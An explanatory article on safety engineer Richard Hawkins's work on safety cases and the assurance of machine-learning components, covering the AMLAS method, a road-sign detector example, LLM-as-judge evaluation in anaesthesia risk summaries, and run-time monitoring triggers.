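# Richard Hawkins on certifying machine learning and the limits of safety assurance

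## Who is Richard Hawkins, and what does it mean to certify software?

Richard Hawkins is a safety engineer and computer scientist at the University of York, in England. He studies safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. For much of his career he has studied how engineers should write these arguments for software. More recently he has asked how they can do so for machine learning (ML), where a program's behaviour comes from example data rather than from rules written by an engineer.

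Hawkins took his doctorate at the University of York in 2006, with a thesis on safety-critical object-oriented software. He has worked as a software safety engineer at BAE Systems, the British defence manufacturer, and as a safety adviser in the nuclear industry. In *From research to practice*, an interview on the university's website, he stresses the practical side of his work. His group does its research alongside companies and regulators, and he regards safety as a matter for lawyers, psychologists and philosophers as well as engineers. The university now lists him as a Senior Lecturer, a member of its Centre for Assuring Autonomy and head of its master's programme in safety-critical systems engineering. The Centre is a partnership between York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering-safety charity, according to the foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. It grew out of the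 Assuring Autonomy International Programme, where Hawkins was a Senior Research Fellow.

Hawkins rarely publishes alone, so it is easy to credit him with positions that belong to a group. His own list, *Publications*, gives nearly fifty works, and he is the sole author of only his thesis and one recent paper. That paper, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), sets out a method for writing safety cases that hold up under challenge, and it is the fullest statement of his own views. He also speaks for himself in the interview, in a short article from 2023, and in his remarks at the launch of York's guidance documents.

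Hawkins's launch remarks are blunter than anything in the papers. In the University of York's *New process to help tech firms develop safer AI* (2022), he called the prevailing approach to assuring autonomous technology "haphazard" and warned that a serious accident would be only a matter of time if companies prioritized getting to market quickly. This was a press release for his own group's work, so it is better evidence of what motivates him than of the state of the industry.

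The guidance is joint work. It consists of AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for an ML component; SACE, its counterpart for a whole autonomous system; and the BIG argument, a 2025 proposal that extends to general-purpose AI. His regular co-authors include Ibrahim Habli, Colin Paterson and John McDermid, all at York.

### Assurance and certification

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety. Certification is the process of assuring that a product or process has stated properties and formally recording this in a certificate.

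Certification and justified confidence do not always coincide. A manufacturer may have excellent grounds for trusting a device that nobody has certified. A certificate may also remain in force after its grounds no longer hold, for instance when a hospital starts using a device in a way that its assessors never considered. Confidence comes in degrees and changes as evidence arrives, but an authority either issues a certificate on a given day or withholds it, so whoever signs has to decide that the confidence is high enough.

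In the York interview, Hawkins describes assurance as understanding what it takes for people to be confident that an autonomous system will operate safely. That description alone would include confidence held for bad reasons. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use the stricter phrase "justified confidence", and a safety case exists to supply the justification. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a short guide from the British government's defence laboratory, distinguishes assurance from a guarantee because assurance gives confidence that adverse events are unlikely but does not promise complete safety.

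### A safety case in miniature

In his 2025 paper, Hawkins uses the example of an infusion pump that delivers insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The terms must be clear before anyone can argue about the claim, so Hawkins attaches a context to each. "Infusion pump" means the device described in a particular design document. "Routine use" means use according to the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable, a common test in British safety practice.

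The argument then proceeds hazard by hazard. The pump's hazard log begins with three entries: blood sugar that falls too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection. Each receives its own claim that the makers have adequately addressed the risk. These claims are still too broad for any one document to support, so the developer goes on dividing them until a piece of evidence bears directly on each. Another part of the example, about how hospitals use the pump, reaches that level quickly:

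- **Claim:** users have adequate training in the use of the pump.
- **Argument:** the training covers correct use, and every user has received it.
- **Evidence:** the training materials and the training records.

The middle line explains why attendance records bear on a patient's safety, and it lets a critic see where the argument is weak. The records show that a nurse took the course, but not that she will set the right dose at the end of a night shift. Hawkins treats such gaps as normal. He writes that safety arguments are mostly inductive in the sense that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out in the 1950s, meaning that the evidence makes the claim more probable without proving it.

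Engineers usually draw such chains in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which links safety claims to argument strategies, context and evidence. Claims appear as boxes ("goals") and evidence as circles ("solutions"), with arrows running from each goal to whatever supports it. Hawkins says GSN is the most common notation of its kind; an alternative is called Claims, Argument, Evidence. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the ideas behind both to research in the 1990s by Tim Kelly and John McDermid at York and by Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard. Hawkins, who works in the same York department, later wrote papers with both Kelly and McDermid.

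The practice is older than the diagrams. Hawkins traces it to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. According to Habli and colleagues, new defence, nuclear power and rail systems in Britain now need a safety case before the authorities will certify and approve them.

It is much harder to establish whether all this has made those industries safer. Habli and colleagues, who are themselves part of the safety case community, found very little serious research on the question. The support they found came largely from interviews and accounts of individual projects, which they call "little more than detailed anecdotes". They point out that most other safety activities are in the same position, partly because companies are unlikely to pay to assure the same system twice just to compare methods. That is a fair defence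 against anyone who claims to have proof of a better method, but the argument for safety cases still rests mainly on their plausibility.

### Two kinds of standard

To certify a system, an authority usually judges it against a published standard. A prescriptive standard, such as DO-178C for aircraft software, sets detailed objectives, processes or techniques that a developer must follow. A goal-based standard sets high-level objectives and requires the developer to argue that the system meets them.

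Suppose two regulators want to control the risk of an insulin overdose. The first might list the reviews and tests that the dose-calculating code has to pass. The second might require the manufacturer to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The manufacturer could then choose its own tests, but would have to explain why they were enough.

Both approaches depend on an argument that the evidence shows the software is safe, but they differ in who makes it. The committee behind a prescriptive standard makes the argument in advance, often without writing it down. The argument is that, in the members' experience, software built this way turns out to be safe enough. An assessor can then check compliance item by item, and two assessors ought to reach the same verdict.

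Under a goal-based standard, the developer makes a new argument for each system. This leaves room for new technology but makes the assessor's job harder, because the assessor has to recognise a bad argument even when it is well presented. Habli and colleagues list weaknesses that earlier researchers had reported, including an imbalance of skills between the people who develop safety cases and the people who assess them.

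British regulators tend to favour goals over prescriptive rules. The University of York's *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025), an account of a symposium at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, reports that speakers from Ofgem, the energy regulator, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation thought Britain was well placed to regulate AI and autonomous systems because its law takes this approach. Their audience was sympathetic, since the Centre's main products are methods for writing safety cases.

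### What machine learning changes

Both kinds of standard were developed around software that people write. An engineer specifies what the program must do, programmers write code to match, and testers check the code against each requirement. In the York interview, Hawkins says that ML is "very different from traditional software" and needs new assurance techniques, and that autonomous systems often work in "very complicated environments". He does not elaborate there, and the detail comes from his joint work, chiefly *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which covers components such as image classifiers but does not cover large language models.

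Their running example is a component that finds and identifies road signs in images from a car's camera. In the simplest version of such a task, the developers collect a training set of *n* pairs, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *x* is an image and each *y* is its correct label, such as "stop sign". They assume that some function *f* assigns the right label to every image, so that *y* = *f*(*x*), but nobody knows how to write *f* down. A learning algorithm therefore approximates *f* with another function, *h*, by adjusting the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how far *h* is from *f*. In practice, the developers can compute the loss only on labelled examples.

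For a conventional program, the specification would describe *f*. Here the data replace the specification, and they fix the value of *f* at only *n* points. A single high-definition video frame contains about 6.2 million numbers, so any training set contains only a tiny fraction of the images the camera could produce. The component is useful only if *h* also works on images that nobody collected, which ML researchers call generalisation, and a low loss on the training images does not establish that it does.

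This change undermines prescriptive standards most directly. They commonly require developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement and show that tests have exercised all of it. But a sign detector has no line of code for stop signs, because its behaviour depends on many learned parameters acting together. Testers could run every line of the program on a handful of images and learn almost nothing about which signs it confuses. Paterson and colleagues conclude that the established methods for assuring safety-related software do not apply to ML components.

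A committee could write new objectives for ML, but it would lack the long experience behind the old ones. When York first published AMLAS, Hawkins said in University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021) that his group had not found a clear and detailed assurance process to accompany ML development. Paterson and colleagues argue that because there is no settled practice, developers need explicit safety cases to explain why their own approach is good enough.

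A goal-based standard works better in principle, because developers of any technology can be required to show that its risk is acceptable. But they must then work out what to put in that argument. In *Assuring the use of AI in wildfire management*, Hawkins (2023) identified the two hardest parts from experience as specifying the safety requirements for the ML component correctly and demonstrating that the data are sufficient. He was writing about a system that detects fires in satellite images, whose developers had to consider the fire's size and intensity, the cloud cover, the type of land and the time of year, since each affects the images. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins, Burton and three colleagues, 2025), which is about cars, also places the specification of requirements among the most significant challenges.

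The setting adds to the difficulty because a public road is an open environment. A user's guide can describe most of the conditions that an insulin pump will meet, but Paterson and colleagues accept that nobody can supply a complete set of the inputs that a car's camera might receive on the road. Safety also depends on more than reading each sign correctly. In one of their examples, a car on a motorway approaches a junction where a sign applies only to vehicles that are leaving. A detector might identify the sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, and a car that then stopped abruptly on the main carriageway could cause an accident. The harm depends on the road layout, the traffic behind and what the rest of the car does with the information. Hawkins made the general point in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* that the assurance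 process has to cover the system, its environment and the interactions between everyone and everything in it.

*The Safety of Autonomy*, which Hawkins co-wrote with McDermid, Calinescu and others, holds that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", although engineers must supplement those processes, especially where ML handles perception and decision-making. This is compatible with the verdict of Paterson and colleagues on established software methods, because the two statements concern different levels of a system. Engineers can still ask what would happen if a car missed a stop sign, how bad the result would be and what else in the car might prevent it, but they can no longer use their usual methods to show that the sign detector will rarely miss one.

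## Can a machine-learned component be certified on its own?

Researchers at York designed AMLAS, their method for assuring ML components, to fill this gap. The method implies that developers can assure a component separately, with its own safety case, but only against safety requirements that come from a particular system in a particular operating context. A sign detector that is adequate in a slow shuttle bus with a human supervisor might be inadequate in a car on a fast road. The component's finished safety case then becomes part of the safety case for the whole system.

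Hawkins and colleagues write about assurance throughout the body of the AMLAS guidance and never speak of "certifying" a component. They tell readers not to use the document in isolation from other safety standards, and they leave domain experts and regulators to decide what level of risk is acceptable. An authority could examine the resulting argument and issue a certificate, but the certificate would have to name the system and conditions assumed in the argument.

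Some safety engineers distrust the focus on components. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, complain that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they think is the opposite of what assurance needs. AMLAS partly meets this objection because it starts from the system's hazards, but the component's safety case assumes that somebody has already identified the right safety requirements for the system. If the system's engineers overlooked a hazard, a component could satisfy every requirement and still contribute to an accident. York offers SACE, its method for whole systems, to fill this gap.

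### The six stages

AMLAS divides the work into six stages, and each contributes a claim and its evidence to the component's safety case.

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system places on it, in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component; the list of safety requirements |
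| 2. Safety requirements | The ML requirements capture the intent of the system's requirements, and the model meets them | Expert reviews or simulations, plus the evidence from later stages |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough for developing and testing the model | A justification of the data requirements; a log of how the team produced the data; checks on the data |
| 4. Learning | The team developed the model in a suitable way | A development log; results on internal test data |
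| 5. Verification | The model meets each ML requirement on inputs that played no part in development | Independent test results, mathematical proofs, or both |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the real system | Integration tests; checks on the hardware and on the assumptions made during development |

Teams carry out these stages alongside development and often repeat them. If a detector fails its tests in heavy rain, they may have to collect more data or reconsider the requirement.

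### From a missed stop sign to a test in fog

Paterson and colleagues work through the stages with their road-sign detector. They offer the numbers as an illustration, not as results from a real car.

The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign, enters a junction at speed and hits another vehicle. Safety engineers first decide how many missed signs are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Suppose they allow *m* misses per 1,000 miles, and the car meets *s* stop signs in that distance. The acceptable probability of missing any one sign is then *m*/*s*. The camera records many frames as the car approaches each sign, so the software that controls the car has several chances to react. The engineers can use the frame rate and the way this software combines detections to work out how many frames the detector must get right. The car's top speed and its braking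 on a bad road determine how early the detector must do this.

The authors arrive at three safety requirements for the detector:

- **SR1:** it must detect any stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** the probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame, since a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision.
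- **SR3:** it must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These requirements do not depend on machine learning. The second stage translates them into quantities that ML developers measure. The detector draws a box around each sign, and developers score the box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. A common summary score, mean average precision (mAP), combines this measure of location with recall (the share of real signs that the detector finds) and precision (the share of reported signs that are real). The first ML requirement, MLR1, is an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The second, MLR2, requires the detector to maintain this score across specified levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

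This translation is the weakest part of the example. The mAP does not measure distance in metres, and because it combines three requirements into one number, a good result on one can hide a poor result on another. The developers must therefore show that a score of 0.90 is enough to satisfy all three. Paterson and colleagues propose to estimate distances from the images and show that a box too inaccurate for the mAP requirement also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. But a safety argument needs the converse, that a box which breaks the 1.2-metre limit also fails the mAP requirement. Otherwise a detector could pass MLR1 and still put signs in the wrong place. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question.

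The data requirements follow from the ML requirements. The images must resemble those from the car's own camera, show signs found on British roads, carry accurate labels, include equal numbers of each sign and cover every viable combination of the listed conditions. Those conditions allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some will not be viable. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not apply in Britain. It also merges the rare wildlife warnings into one class, discards surplus speed-limit signs and adds synthetic images of heavy rain. An assessor might still object that German roads differ from British ones in other ways, such as which side the traffic drives on.

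The team chooses YOLO, a widely used object detector, and starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. It trains many candidate models, and several meet the requirements, so the team has to weigh missed signs against false alarms and record the reasons for its choice.

Verification then uses images that the developers have not seen, including extra examples of difficult conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. In the authors' illustration, the mAP declines as they add artificial fog and drops below 0.90 when the fog passes 0.5 on their scale. If the car will never meet fog that thick in normal operation, they can argue that the detector is robust enough. A tool called DeepCert can also prove that fog below a certain level will not change the classification of any image in the verification set. The proof covers only those images, and somebody still has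 to establish what 0.5 corresponds to on a real road. Hawkins and colleagues similarly say in the guidance that proving a network tolerates tiny changes to the pixels of one image gives little indication of how it will perform in rain.

Finally, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the network's parameters less precisely. This may make the detector worse, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware and checks the results against SR1, SR2 and SR3. An assessor can now trace the argument from a collision at a junction to a set of foggy photographs and challenge any step.

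### Why a high average score does not establish safety

Hawkins lists among his publications a 2026 *IEEE Software* article with Paterson, Habli and Borg, "Safe Machine Learning: Why Performance Is Not Enough". The AMLAS guidance and the worked example give several reasons for the title's claim.

An average usually gives every error the same weight. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph. Two detectors could each be right 99% of the time while one made mostly harmless mistakes and the other mostly dangerous ones.

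An average score also hides where the errors fall. If 1% of the test images show dense fog, a detector could miss every sign in fog and still score 99%. The guidance gives a medical example, a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure. 93.6% of its training data came from men, so a high overall score on such data would be little evidence of how well the model worked for women.

The timing of errors also matters. In another of the guidance's examples, a pedestrian detector must be 80% accurate, and the car compensates for mistakes by taking the majority result over a series of frames. If errors in different frames were independent, a majority of five frames would be right about 94% of the time. But a pedestrian in fog may be hard to see in all five, and then voting barely helps. Voting does help with the erratic errors described in a University of York article on safety assurance,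 where an algorithm might rate an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one frame and 26% likely in the next, although the two look identical to a person. A safety engineer therefore needs to know whether the detector's errors tend to persist across frames, as well as how many it makes.

Performance still matters, because a detector with a very low score could not satisfy SR1. But the score is evidence of safety only if someone has derived the threshold from a hazard and checked it in the relevant conditions. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives targets for the neural network in an aircraft's emergency braking system from numerical safety objectives for the system, and observes that the relationship between the two is often unclear.

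In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, the engineer George Pappas explains that safety engineers restrict the conditions in which a system operates until it performs safely enough, whereas ML developers try to build models that work in all environments. A single average of a model's performance suits the ML developers' aim better than the safety engineers'.

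### What the healthcare review found

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, found the same reliance on performance scores at two medical ML companies. One company's product helps radiologists read mammograms, and the other's identifies patients at high risk of unplanned care. The review's lead author worked at NHS Digital, then the technology body of England's health service. The reviewers held three one-hour workshops with each company and compared its existing practice with AMLAS, stage by stage.

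Much of the method was familiar to the companies. Both kept some data back for testing, refined their models repeatedly and considered how the output would affect patients. But neither explicitly derived ML safety requirements from those of the wider system, and neither set safety requirements for its data. They judged safety mostly by performance. The mammogram company told the reviewers that "if the model is more accurate with its binary decision it is safer", although it added that the safety of the whole service involved more than performance scores.

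The reviewers also found gaps in AMLAS:

- It did not specify where doctors and other health professionals should take part.
- It had no explicit requirement to test whether a model treated subgroups of patients fairly.
- It gave the manufacturer most of the responsibility for safe deployment, although a hospital that installs the product has to share it.
- It said too little about monitoring and changing a model after deployment.

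The reviewers could not decide which of the four data properties (relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance) should cover gradual changes in the patient population. One company doubted that it could find enough extra data for independent verification, and the companies generally felt that software should fill in most of the logs.

Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS had "clear utility" in healthcare but needed supplementary guidance, which the NHS has since published. Their evidence is modest. They consulted only two companies and did not build a complete safety case. Habli was a co-author, and York's own programme funded the work. The two manufacturers found the method sensible and thought they could follow it, but the review did not show that it makes patients safer.

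Later experience supports the reviewers' concern about deployment. Paterson and colleagues report that when developers applied AMLAS to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, clinical use revealed hazards they had missed during design. In one case, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue, an error that a score counting only correct diagnoses would not have recorded. The developers had to revisit their original hazard analysis.

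AMLAS has still had little independent evaluation. Borg and others applied it in a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system. Paterson and colleagues cite that safety case as impartial evidence of the method's benefits and limits, though Borg has since co-authored the *IEEE Software* article.

### Can the approach cover language models?

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error, but large language models differ more from those AMLAS was written for. The first stage transfers easily, since engineers can still ask how a wrong answer might hurt someone. The data and learning stages are much harder to apply. A hospital that buys access to a general-purpose model did not choose the training data and will rarely have the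 developer's log. It has to rely more on checking the model's output, and errors in free text may not be as clearly defined as a missed stop sign.

In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) examine a popular way to do this checking, in which a second language model scores the output of the first. They argue that the safety case should focus on the evidence from such checks, whatever techniques the developers used to improve the model. The same four authors have a paper called *Arguing the Safety of Agentic AI using LLM-as-Judge Evaluations* at SAFECOMP 2026, a safety engineering conference.

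Their test case is assessing risks before an operation under general anaesthetic. They consider a patient who once received bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to oxygen for life. Anaesthetists routinely give high concentrations of oxygen, which can cause severe and sometimes fatal lung damage in such a patient. The warning may be in an old record, where it is easy to miss.

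With help from a clinician, the authors used language models to simulate a clinic. One model acts as the anaesthetist and writes a summary of the patient's risks. Others act as specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write summaries from the same record. The judge, which the authors call the adjudicator, compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100. Coverage of the specialist's risks counts for 30%, critical items for 30%, correctness and specificity for 20%, and the order of priorities and the recommended actions for 10% each.

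As an additional safeguard, the score for critical items cannot exceed 0.40 if the anaesthetist's summary omits a major one. With perfect marks elsewhere, the total would still be 30 + 12 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 82, which the scheme grades as "medium" agreement. The scheme therefore also caps the total at 69, which makes the grade "low" and sends the case to a human reviewer.

Clegg and colleagues found serious weaknesses in this design. The cap works only if the specialist's summary contains the item that the anaesthetist's summary lacks. If both summaries omit the bleomycin, the patient's case could receive a high score, because the scheme measures agreement between the models rather than whether their assessment of the patient is correct.

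The coverage calculation was also hard to trust. When the authors asked how the judge worked it out, the model described dividing the number of the specialist's items that the anaesthetist had matched by the specialist's total. The instructions that the model had drafted for the judge did not contain this formula. Even with the formula, the judge would have to treat "SpO₂" and "arterial oxygen saturation" as the same thing. Other instructions told it to "penalise" inaccuracies without specifying by how much. The judge could also take marks off a summary that said "low oxygen" without giving a figure, although an anaesthetist would know what to do with or without one.

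The paper examines what such a judge could prove but does not measure how well it performs. The authors give no error rates because, they say, these depend on the model. They also had to shorten most of the specialists' instructions because long ones confused the models, a problem they expected further development to solve.

Clegg and colleagues conclude that a judge's verdict can support a safety claim only under demanding conditions. Developers must define each measure numerically, trace the judgment to the evidence behind it and have ordinary software do the arithmetic. They must also justify the weights by the risk to the patient, so that good marks for minor matters cannot outweigh a dangerous omission. These conditions would make the calculation reliable, but the judge would still supply some of the numbers used in it. Clegg and colleagues accept that judgments such as whether a statement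 is "factually supported" will remain difficult to assure.

The prospects are better when the judge has a narrower task. *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide whether a simulated conversation between a patient and a clinical chatbot passes or fails a safety check. According to Clegg and colleagues, the study reports that the best models outperformed clinicians in a blinded assessment of 240 dialogues. Developers can compare such verdicts with experts' verdicts and count the errors, much as they would for a sign detector. Clegg and colleagues note that most reports of adequate performance in safety-critical settings come from classification tasks like this one, where the judge does not have to notice what a long document has left out.

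A good error rate in one setting may not hold in another. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 language models as judges of safety. The models could learn from new information, but they were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety departed from their prior assumptions. This is a particular problem for AMLAS, where context determines what counts as safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and that different judges often disagreed about the same input. UK AISI describes a joint exercise by government AI institutes in which model judges were more lenient than human evaluators because they missed nuances and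 inconsistencies.

Adding more judges would therefore help only if they made different mistakes. Clegg and colleagues suggest using disagreement between evaluators to trigger human review, which is more defensible than using the scores to replace the reviewer. A low score gives a doctor a reason to recheck the patient's record, but a high score cannot justify skipping that check until the developers have shown, on records where experts already know the answer, how often the judge gives high scores to summaries that omit something like bleomycin.

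## How much doubt may remain when a system is approved?

A developer who completes all six stages of AMLAS still has no proof that the component is safe, since safety arguments are mostly inductive. Hawkins builds on Toulmin's model of an argument, which accounts for the remaining doubt. In this model, an argument has a claim, data, and a warrant, which is the reason for thinking that the data bear on the claim. It also has a qualifier, which indicates how strongly the data support the claim, and rebuttals, which are the circumstances in which the claim would be false. Much of Hawkins's 2025 paper is about getting developers to look for the rebuttals themselves.

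An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge or evidence that weakens confidence in a safety claim. In the road-sign example, one deficit was not knowing how well artificial fog matched real fog. Further work can narrow such gaps but will never close them all, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. In a 2009 paper on how much software assurance is sufficient, Hawkins and Tim Kelly proposed that developers look for deficits as they build the argument, consider how each could affect safety, and then either reduce it or justify leaving it. This reasoning resembles the "as low as reasonably practicable" test for risk, and also depends on judgment.

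A measured failure rate would make the decision easier, but software engineers can rarely show that the rate is low enough. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in ten million hours, testers would need to run it for about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years, without a failure. In a 2010 article on software assurance and integrity, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly observe that many standards rely instead on the quality of the development process. They see a "large inductive gap" in this approach. A careful team is more likely to write good software, but that does not establish how often a particular program will fail.

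### Risk, confidence and operation

Many safety cases mix claims about the system with claims about the people and methods behind it. Hawkins complains that the result is large and "often rambling", so readers lose track of how the developer has controlled each hazard. He proposes dividing the case into three linked arguments.

The risk argument contains only claims with a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. In a safety case for an insulin pump, a claim about the maximum dose limit would belong there, but a claim about the designer's qualifications would not.

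Those qualifications belong in a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust a specific part of the risk argument. An assurance claim point (ACP), a label on the GSN diagram, marks that part and refers the reader to the separate argument. Hawkins wants developers to write confidence arguments only to answer a particular doubt, because material added "just in case" distracts from the risks.

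The operational argument covers what has to happen once the system is in use. An engineer might calculate a component's failure rate assuming that it will be serviced at certain intervals. An operational claim point (OCP) links that calculation to an argument that the servicing is taking place. Operators can then focus on the claims that depend on what they do.

Under this arrangement, the regulator can examine the maintenance plan before approving the system, but no one can know yet whether anyone will follow it, because there are no service records.

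### The Nimrod review and Leveson's criticisms

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He found that it had missed the key dangers, and that preparing it with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. Hawkins reads this as support for safety cases, if people use them well. But the review also shows that a safety case can reassure people without making them safer.

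Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is probably the best-known critic of the approach. Hawkins draws three charges from her work:

- **Confirmation bias:** developers look for evidence that the system is safe and tend to ignore evidence that it is not.
- **After-the-fact assurance:** they write the case once the design is finished, when it can no longer influence the design.
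- **Paperwork:** they produce the case because somebody requires a document.

The problems reinforce each other, since a team that starts late is under more pressure to conclude that the system is safe. Hawkins accepts that all three occur, but disagrees with the critics about whether they are inherent in the method. One common objection is that a safety case starts by presuming the system is safe and so invites bias. Hawkins replies that developers should set out to discover whether the top claim holds.

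### Developers as their own critics

Other researchers have responded to these criticisms with new notations and software tools. Hawkins thinks the existing notations are good enough and that the process needs to change. He cites Haddon-Cave's finding that the purpose of safety cases was clear but practical guidance on constructing one was limited. His own method has six stages:

1. Develop one level of the risk argument.
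2. Identify challenges to it.
3. Choose a response to each challenge.
4. Carry out the responses, then return to stage 1 for the next level.
5. Obtain an independent review, if necessary at several points.
6. Monitor the case and update it throughout the system's life.

Hawkins writes that, in current practice, the search for challenges usually begins only when the finished case is reviewed. Under his method, developers challenge each level of the argument before they build the next, while they can still change the design easily. He tells them to focus on challenges that could seriously threaten the case, because a long list of trivial ones would make the work unmanageable.

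Hawkins borrows a distinction between two kinds of challenge from the philosopher John Pollock. Suppose a security team holds a structured brainstorm and claims, on that basis, to have identified every threat to a system. Finding a threat missing from the team's register is a rebuttal, because it is evidence that the claim is false. Objecting that brainstorming is a poor way to find threats is an undercutting challenge. The team might still have found every threat, but the brainstorm is no longer a good reason to believe it did.

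The team can dispute these challenges. In Hawkins's example, the team replies that the missing threat is unrealistic where the system operates and that published standards recommend structured brainstorms. The second reply is rather weak, because a recommended technique can still fail on a particular occasion. GSN can record the whole exchange, and Hawkins wants developers to keep it in a separate view so that later readers can judge the replies.

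He allows five responses to a challenge:

- rebut it, by showing that it is wrong or irrelevant;
- change the system or the risk argument;
- add a confidence argument;
- add an operational argument;
- monitor the system for evidence that would make the challenge valid.

### The pump and the missing allergy

Hawkins demonstrates the method on the insulin pump. This is a realistic example because the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers of infusion pumps to submit safety assurance cases, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). Hawkins finds five challenges to the first level of the pump's risk argument, which covers the three hazards in the log.

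| Challenge | Response | Change to the case |
|---|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Confidence argument | New claims about the engineers' qualifications, independent review and document control |
| Somebody may modify the pump | Rebuttal | Pre-release tests indicate that the pump is tamper-proof, so the challenge moves off the main diagram |
| Hospitals may use the pump in unplanned ways | Operational argument | New claims about the manual, training and independent audits |
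| The hazard log may be incomplete | Confidence and operational arguments | New claims about how the team searched for hazards and how users will report new ones |
| Past use of infusion pumps has revealed a hazard missing from the log: allergic reactions to the materials | Change | The log gains a fourth hazard, and the risk argument gains a claim that the developers have adequately addressed it |

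The last two rows are connected. The developers argue that the hazard log is complete because their search was rigorous, clearly defined and correctly followed, and involved experienced people and a thorough review. But this search missed the allergic reactions. Hawkins adds the hazard and its claim, but he does not consider whether the omission undermines the claims about the search. An assessor should, because whatever made the team miss one hazard may have made it miss others. The inductive gap that Habli, Hawkins and Kelly described for software also applies here, since a good process is only indirect evidence of a complete log.

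Hawkins calls the example simple and leaves validation to future work, which is meant to include more complex systems and trials by independent developers. The paper therefore contains no evidence that teams using the six stages find more hazards than other teams.

He does not apply the stages to an ML component in that paper, but the road-sign detector can illustrate them. The objection that its German images may not represent British roads is an undercutting challenge, because the detector might still work well in Britain. A British trial in which it missed too many signs would be a rebuttal. The developers could answer the first challenge by collecting British images or by making a confidence argument that the differences do not affect detection. They could also monitor the images the camera receives on the road, but this would leave part of the question open when the car was approved.

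### Turning doubts into monitors

Monitoring is useful only if somebody has worked out what to look for. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) work out what to monitor from the safety case. Using a self-driving car's object detector as an example, they go through the safety argument and ask what could happen during operation to defeat each part of it. For each possibility, they specify what to monitor, a criterion for judging the results and a trigger for action.

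Conditions on the road may differ from those in the tests. To detect this, the car would measure properties of its camera images, such as light levels and colours, and the trigger would be images outside the range that the tests covered. Other triggers are a camera left uncalibrated for more than six months and an unapproved version of the software. For missed pedestrians, the trigger is a rate per 1,000 miles that exceeds the rate in testing by 10%. In the example, the test results were comfortably better than the safety requirement, so this trigger should give a warning before the car breaches the requirement.

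The pedestrian trigger would be hard to use in practice. Suppose testers recorded two misses per 1,000 miles, which would put the trigger at 2.2. Even if the underlying rate stayed the same, nearly a third of all 1,000-mile stretches would have three or more misses. A 10% rise would stand out from chance by two standard deviations only after about 400 misses, or 200,000 miles. Some misses may also go uncounted, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will not record the failure unless another sensor detects the pedestrian or a person notices the miss.

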